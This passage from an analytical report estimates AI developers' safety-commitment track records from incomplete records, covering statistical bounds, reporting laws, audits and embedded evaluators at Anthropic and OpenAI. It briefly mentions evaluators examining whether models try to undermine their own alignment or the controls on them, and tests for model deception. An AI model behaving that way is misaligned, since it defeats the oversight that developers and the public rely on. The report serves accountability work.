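The two errors affect only 5% of the 37 commitments, but correcting them lowers the estimate by 11 points at an odds ratio of one fifth and by 13 points at an η of 3. The effect is larger than the share of errors because the auditor uses the visible record to estimate the hidden part.

The first row shows the effect of changing one code in the developer's favour, as might happen if a company successfully disputed the interpretation of a clause. With only four broken commitments, a single code matters a great deal. Mathur and VanderWeele had the same problem with 15 studies on optimism and diet. Only two of the studies lacked a favourable significant result, and the worst-case estimate based on those two had a margin of error that covered almost every possible correlation.

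Two people should therefore code each commitment independently, and the auditor should rerun the analysis with every seriously disputed code reversed. These checks matter because Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

### One secrecy policy, many commitments

Seven of the developer's ten undisclosed commitments are about security. If one policy forbids staff to discuss security, the auditor has observed a single decision to stay silent about all seven.

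The outcomes may also be connected, since one underfunded security team could break all seven promises and a good team could keep them all. At an odds ratio of one fifth, each promise has a 47% chance of having been kept. The chance that the developer broke all seven is then about 1% if the outcomes are independent, but 53% if the promises were either all kept or all broken.

The average keep rate is 68% whether or not the seven commitments are linked. But if they are linked, that average is misleading, because the developer's actual rate would be about 78% if it kept all seven and 59% if it broke them all. An auditor should report both possible rates and say which commitments share a policy or a team.

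Mathur and VanderWeele have a version of their method for results that come in groups. The 75 video-game studies came from 40 papers, and results from the same paper may resemble each other. When the researchers treated every result as independent, an η of 5 was enough to bring the lower end of the margin of error down to a correlation of 0.10, but when they allowed for the groups, an η of 3 was enough.

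### When one promise matters most

A keep rate gives a promise to pause development the same weight as a promise to publish a blog post, though most people would weigh them differently. If one of the 37 commitments is a promise to pause, and the auditor gives it a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, the total weight is 46.

If the promise to pause is one of the four broken commitments, the worst-case range falls from 49–89% to 39–72%. Even if the developer kept every commitment whose outcome it didn't disclose, its weighted record would be worse than its unweighted resolved-only rate. If the outcome of the promise to pause is undisclosed instead, the range is 39–91%, and more than a fifth of the total weight depends on whether the developer kept it.

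A weight of ten is hard to defend over a weight of five or fifty. Manski argues that society should decide how much each outcome matters, while researchers determine which outcomes are possible. An auditor can follow this division by publishing the unweighted codes and letting readers apply their own weights.

A few promises are too important to average with the others. If a developer failed to pause when it had promised to, readers need to know that, however well it kept its other promises. The auditor should choose these promises before looking at the outcomes, so that a critic can't pick whichever ones the company broke, and list them separately.

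### Choosing a plausible range

An auditor who wants to report a range must decide which values of the odds ratio or η are plausible. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest making the weakest possible assumptions, asking experts, using data or trying a grid of values, and say researchers can combine these.

Some data come from the precedents in medicine and climate policy. Mathur and VanderWeele also estimated η for 58 large meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. η averaged 1.17 but varied widely. The table applies several of these values to the invented developer. A 95th percentile is a value that only one in twenty meta-analyses would exceed.

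| Source of η | η | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 58 meta-analyses | 1.17 | 79% |
| Top medical journals, 95th percentile | 1.62 | 74% |
| Newer antidepressants | 2.4 | 65% |
| Emissions targets | about 2.8 | 62% |
| All 58 meta-analyses, 95th percentile | 3.51 | 56% |
| Older antidepressants | 15 | Impossible with 37 commitments |

The emissions targets are the closest match to AI commitments. A range of 1 to 3 for η would be reasonable for promises that a developer could safely discuss. That range gives a keep rate of 60% to 82%, so the claim of 70% is not secure.

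The low average for the meta-analyses may not carry over to AI developers. Mathur and VanderWeele had expected more bias, and their preliminary evidence suggests that it was low because meta-analysts had found results that the original papers played down, or had asked the researchers for them. An auditor who relies on company announcements does not search for such results or ask the company for them.

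Monotone disclosure may not hold for security promises, so η could be below 1 for them. Higgins and colleagues allow the odds ratio to differ between groups and recommend using the reasons for missing outcomes where these are known. In the haloperidol trials, they assumed that patients who left because the drug wasn't helping had not improved, and that patients who lost contact were as likely to have improved as the rest of their group.

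An auditor could similarly assume, again, that the developer kept its four most sensitive security commitments as often as the visible ones. With an odds ratio of one fifth for the other 11 hidden commitments, the keep rate is 72% instead of 68%. The 70% claim then holds, but only if readers accept the security reason for treating those four differently.

Assuming monotone disclosure means treating the direction of the bias as certain. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson, 2023) lets researchers treat that direction as probable instead. An auditor who thinks hidden commitments are probably worse could therefore still give some weight to odds ratios above 1.

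### Why the range should come before the scores

An auditor who has already seen the results can choose a range that produces the desired conclusion. The claim of 70% fails just below an odds ratio of one quarter. A friendly auditor could stop at one third, where the rate is 73%, and report that the claim passed, while a hostile one could go down to one fifth and report that it failed. Both ranges sound reasonable, so readers could not detect the manipulation.

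The auditor should publish the range of assumptions about the hidden record, with reasons, before scoring any commitments. Choosing the range afterwards would be much like outcome switching in clinical trials, which has the same remedy. Higgins and colleagues likewise advise researchers to decide how they will treat each reason for missing data before they see the data.

Sometimes an auditor learns something during scoring that makes the range look wrong, such as a previously unknown secrecy rule. The auditor can then add a second range, as long as they explain the change and still report the original result.

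### Deciding with a range

People who use a track record often have to act before anyone can narrow the range of commitments a developer may have kept. Suppose a government agency is choosing between two AI developers and wants the one that keeps a larger share of its commitments. If developer A has kept between 60% and 82% of its commitments and developer B has kept between 50% and 95%, either could have the better record.

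Manski describes several reasonable ways to choose. Under the *maximin* rule, the agency compares the worst cases and picks A, because 60% is better than 50%. Under *minimax regret*, it compares how far each option could fall short of the other. A could fall short by up to 35 points, if A's rate is 60% and B's is 95%. B could fall short by up to 32 points, if B's rate is 50% and A's is 82%, so the agency would pick B. If it considered every value in each range equally likely, it would also pick B, but only narrowly, since the midpoints are 71% for A and 72.5% for B.

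The agency might also be able to split the contract. By Manski's formula, the share that goes to B should be

35 / (35 + 32) = 52%.

The largest possible mistake then falls to about 17 points, because the agency is never entirely wrong. But splitting isn't always possible, and it could be a bad idea if a second supplier doubled the number of places where something could go badly wrong.

These rules can give different answers, and Manski doesn't claim that any of them is always best. The choice depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. An agency that cares more about avoiding a disaster than about getting a slightly better supplier has good reason to prefer maximin. It should also look at the most important promises individually before it compares averages.

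### A template for reporting a track record

The template below uses the invented developer. It assumes that the promise to pause is one of the undisclosed commitments and that the developer withdrew nothing.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| List | 40 commitments; the auditor published the list, the coding rules and the range for η before scoring |
| Codes | 18 kept, 4 broken, 10 undisclosed, 5 undecidable, 3 not triggered |
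| Withdrawn before falling due | None |
| Resolved-only rate | 82% of 22 commitments |
| Worst-case range | 49–89% of 37; 56–88% without the undecidable commitments |
| Range under the chosen assumption | 60–82%, if kept commitments are one to three times as likely to become public as broken ones |
| Tipping point | "At least 70% kept" requires 8 of the 15 unresolved commitments to have been kept |
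| Effect of coding errors | At an η of 3, the rate falls from 60% to 47% if two "kept" codes are wrong |
| Linked commitments | One secrecy policy covers seven undisclosed security commitments |
| Most important commitments | Promise to pause: undisclosed |

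## Audits with inside access and required reporting

Ten of the invented developer's commitments are undisclosed, and no statistical method can reveal whether it kept them. To find out, someone has to make the company report what it did, or go inside and look. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some reporting, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Each approach can show whether a developer kept some of its commitments, but leaves others unresolved.

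### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

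Developers also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and they must tell the office about critical safety incidents. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

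The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The code of practice, which the European Commission published that July, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. For the most capable models, signatories send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each model's risks. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. In most cases they must also have independent evaluators test the model.

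| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California | Usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
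| Enforcement | State attorney general, since January 2026 | State attorney general, from January 2027 | European Commission, since August 2026 |

Besides adding documents to the public record, SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The unravelling argument assumes that companies cannot lie, and a legal penalty for lying makes that assumption somewhat more realistic. An auditor can therefore give a little more weight to a company's claim that it kept a promise in its framework.

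SB 53 also lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can then record what kind of information is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true.

### What reporting duties leave out

The reporting duties mostly concern catastrophic risks and the developer's own framework. They don't make it easier to check whether a company keeps a voluntary promise to protect children or fund research on societal risks, unless the company also wrote that promise into the framework. The company chooses the framework's wording, so it can give the state a weaker document than its voluntary policy, as Gallagher accused Anthropic of doing.

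Whether a developer must report stolen model weights depends partly on how the rules define an incident. A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the public report on a new model doesn't have to show that the protection works. If someone steals the weights, California counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Signatories of the EU code must report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, to the AI Office within five days. The AI Office could therefore know that a developer had broken its security commitment while everyone else still had to code the outcome as undisclosed.

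The fines may also be too small to change much. The maximum fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover, while in the EU a company with a turnover of €500 million could be fined €15 million, or 3%. It is also unclear whether California will impose its fines, since its attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating OpenAI's alleged violations. The US law on reporting clinical trial results achieved little while the FDA hardly enforced it.

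The US federal government has relied more on private dealings with the companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the administration would share its plan for vetting new models only with selected companies. If outsiders don't know what a test is, they can't tell whether a company passed it. In October, the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

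Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a promise to accept audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes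 any problems.

Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement, and at first it had no dates either. The six signatories agreed to some dates in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

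At the start of December, an auditor would code all five promises as not triggered. Most will be easy to judge once their dates arrive, but the last will be almost impossible to judge, because a company that never holds the meeting can say that it aimed to. The promise to hire an auditor is clear but easy to keep, since a company only has to sign a contract and, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires those reports to be published. All six companies could therefore keep this promise without the public learning whether any undisclosed commitment was kept.

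### Reviewing whether a company follows its framework

An audit is more useful for judging a company's track record if it checks whether the company kept its commitments. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent reviewer check whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable. A company can comply fully with an inadequate framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission compliance reviews when the proposal appeared.

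How much a reviewer can determine depends on the evidence they see. Homewood and colleagues sort this evidence into four kinds. The last column of the table applies them to the promise of an insider threat program.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts | The company gave a team the job |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | The team has written procedures |
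| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | Staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | The system raises an alert when someone copies weights without permission |

In the least thorough version of the proposal, the reviewer uses only structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place without disclosing the result. The review might help the company's board, but an outside auditor would learn almost nothing from the announcement. In the most thorough version, the reviewer uses all four kinds of evidence, and the company publishes a summary and gives details privately to people who need them.

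The reviewer also has to turn the framework into something they can check. They could, for example, list specific controls and see whether the company has each one. Wang and colleagues wrote similar tests for vague White House promises, and the drawback is the same, since the reviewer's list may demand more or less than the company promised. If the company agrees to the list in advance, though, it in effect replaces its vague promise with a clear one.

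Reviews may improve conduct as well as measure it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees worked better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But staff may censor themselves, and every additional person with access is a security risk. Homewood and colleagues also cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties had caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers would need careful supervision, especially when they examine how a company protects its model weights.

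### How much an audit can rule out

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how certain an audit's conclusions are. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and examines more of the organisation.

At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. For example, the auditor could confirm that a model passes a safety test the auditor ran, but could not rule out that the company gives its own staff a version without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues considered this level the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.

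AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies. The auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and considers risks across the whole company. An audit of an insider threat program at this level should rule out an honest mistake or a program that exists only on paper, but an organised effort to mislead the auditor could still succeed.

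At AAL-3, the auditor would have to make fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Neither level is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to develop them.

An auditor who codes a commitment as kept should therefore record the level of the evidence and the date of the finding. A "kept" code that rests on AAL-1 could be wrong if the company lied, so the auditor should include it among the codes to reverse when testing for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days, and they propose that findings expire when their assumptions stop being true.

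### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The pledge, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, includes letting them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

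METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

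The first results came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

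METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evaluators' judgement therefore matters more, because another team might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

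This assessment concerns the effects of AI on research, not whether Anthropic kept its commitments, so it directly answers that question for few of them. It could still help with commitments that depend on a capability threshold, because an outsider with inside access is less likely than the company to overlook inconvenient evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

Inside access can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It published an original and an updated version of the review, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. A scorecard based only on the first public version would have missed those changes.

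### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because the two are too close, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors act with the authority of the state.

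The objection about social ties is most serious where the evidence is ambiguous, as METR says much of it was. Friends are unlikely to overlook a missing security program, but they might accept a generous interpretation of a borderline result. Anthropic can also end the access, but everyone would notice if it did so after a critical report. The greater danger is that evaluators soften their findings to avoid losing access.

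Funding from developers creates a similar pressure on evaluators. Anthropic also hired Accenture, a consulting company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and preventing companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

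### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all of which study AI models. They will assess OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, and the alignment of its models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

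Two of the assessors have described their terms. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, and will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither project could have finished by early December.

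Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise earlier. The Hugging Face incident, for example, happened during development. Testing the public version of a model also can't show whether a developer kept its promises about internal use, such as the safeguards OpenAI promised for its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex.

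The agreement also gives Apollo Research the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable for the same reason as METR's table of redactions. If an assessor isn't allowed to say what the company withheld, readers can't tell whether a report with no bad findings means that nothing was wrong or that the assessor never saw the relevant files.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge. An auditor should list those two promises separately. Altman could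 still keep his pledge if the pilot leads to wider access, so calling it broken would be premature unless a deadline has passed.

A delay before publication is less harmful than a redaction, but it can distort a track record if good findings are published sooner than bad ones. Using the same delay for every report would prevent that. The agreed scope matters even more, because an assessor who studies deception by models will not discover whether the company runs an insider threat program, however good the access is. When a company helps to choose the questions, the commitments that assessors check may not be representative of the rest.

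### Checking a random sample

An auditor can avoid that problem by selecting at random. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out the method, which statisticians call *double sampling*, in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). Interviews got more answers than postal questionnaires but were more expensive, so they proposed posting questionnaires to everyone and then interviewing a random sample of those who hadn't replied. If interviewers visited one in three of these people, each interview would count three times in the final estimate.

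For safety commitments, the public record corresponds to the postal questionnaire and an inside audit to the interview. Suppose the auditor draws five of the invented developer's ten undisclosed commitments at random, gets full access to the evidence on them, and finds that the developer kept three and broke two. Each of the five stands for two commitments, so the estimate is that the developer kept six of the ten. Together with the 18 it was already known to have kept, that makes

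18 + 10 × (3/5) = 24.

Inside access doesn't settle whether the five undecidable commitments were kept, because the problem is their wording. The estimated keep rate therefore ranges from 24 in 37 (65%) if none of them counts as kept to 29 in 37 (78%) if all of them do.

The auditor knows for certain only that the developer has kept at least 21 commitments and broken at least six. Ten are still unresolved.

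| | All 37 triggered | Without the 5 undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| Certain before the draw | 49–89% | 56–88% |
| Certain after the draw | 57–84% | 66–81% |
| Estimated after the draw | 65–78% | 75% |

The last row needs no assumption about why the developer kept the outcomes secret, because the developer had no influence over which five commitments the auditor drew. This is a big advantage over most of the earlier ways to narrow the range, which needed some guess about the hidden record.

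The estimate is still uncertain because five is a very small sample. If the developer had kept only three of the ten, the auditor would have drawn all three about 8% of the time. That is too likely to dismiss by the usual 5% standard, and a conventional 95% margin of error would exclude none of the values that remain possible. An auditor should report the estimate as a fair best guess, alongside the range that is certain to contain the true number.

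Random follow-up becomes more precise when the list is longer. Suppose ten developers had identical public records, and an auditor checked a random 50 of their 100 undisclosed commitments and found that they had kept 30. Excluding the undecidable commitments, the group's estimated keep rate would again be 75%, but now with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The certain range would still be 66% to 81%. This would give governments a good measure of the industry, though not of any single company.

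### The chance of catching a broken promise

A small sample is better at detecting that something is wrong than at measuring how much. If the developer broke three of its ten undisclosed commitments and the auditor checked five at random, 21 of the 252 possible samples would miss all three. The auditor would find at least one broken commitment about 92% of the time.

| Broken among the ten | Auditor checks 3 | Auditor checks 5 | Auditor checks 8 |
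|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 98% |
| 3 | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 92% | 99.6% | 100% |

A single broken promise is easy to miss, so the auditor should always check the most important commitments, such as a promise to pause, and use the random draw for the rest. The figures also hold only if the auditor recognises a broken promise on seeing the evidence. If the company can disguise some of them, so that the auditor has only a 70% chance of recognising each one, the 92% falls to 75%. A random draw therefore works best when the auditor has the deeper access of the higher assurance levels.

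The estimate and the chance of detection are no longer valid if the company picks the items. Suppose it had kept five of the ten and showed the auditor only those five. An auditor who treated them as a random sample would conclude that the company had kept all ten. Excluding the undecidable commitments, the estimate would be 88% when the true figure was 72%. The auditor could still raise the bottom of the certain range, because the company did keep those five, but would learn nothing about the other five.

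A company can interfere in less obvious ways too. If it refuses access to one of the five commitments, the auditor should calculate the result both ways rather than draw a replacement, which would let the company remove its worst case. With three kept, one broken and one refused, the estimate would be 75% if the refused commitment was broken and 81% if it was kept. The auditor should also accept only evidence that dates from before the draw, or a company could set up a missing program after learning it would be checked.

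Random follow-up would reduce some of the drawbacks that worry Homewood and colleagues. The reviewer needs to see files on five commitments instead of ten, and the public needs to know only whether each was kept or broken, which would be of very little use to a thief. The auditors that the six companies must hire under the White House accord could use this method if their contracts let them draw the random sample.

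### Testing a promise from outside

Some promises can be tested without the company's cooperation. If a developer promises to accept reports of flaws from outsiders, anyone can send one and see what happens. An early check of this kind, in 2024, involved sending test vulnerability reports to companies.

Such a test avoids a weakness of the scorecards, which can credit a company for a web page describing a reporting channel even if nobody reads the messages. A company that doesn't recognise the test also can't choose which report to answer well. Testers should use real but minor flaws where they can, because invented ones waste security staff's time.

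One unanswered flaw report is weak evidence against a company, because even a company that answers 80% of reports misses one in five. If each report had the same independent chance of an answer, that company would miss three out of three less than 1% of the time. Testers should spread their reports over several months so that a single absence or broken mailbox is less likely to explain all the failures. They should also decide beforehand what counts as an adequate reply, because an automatic acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone looked into the flaw.
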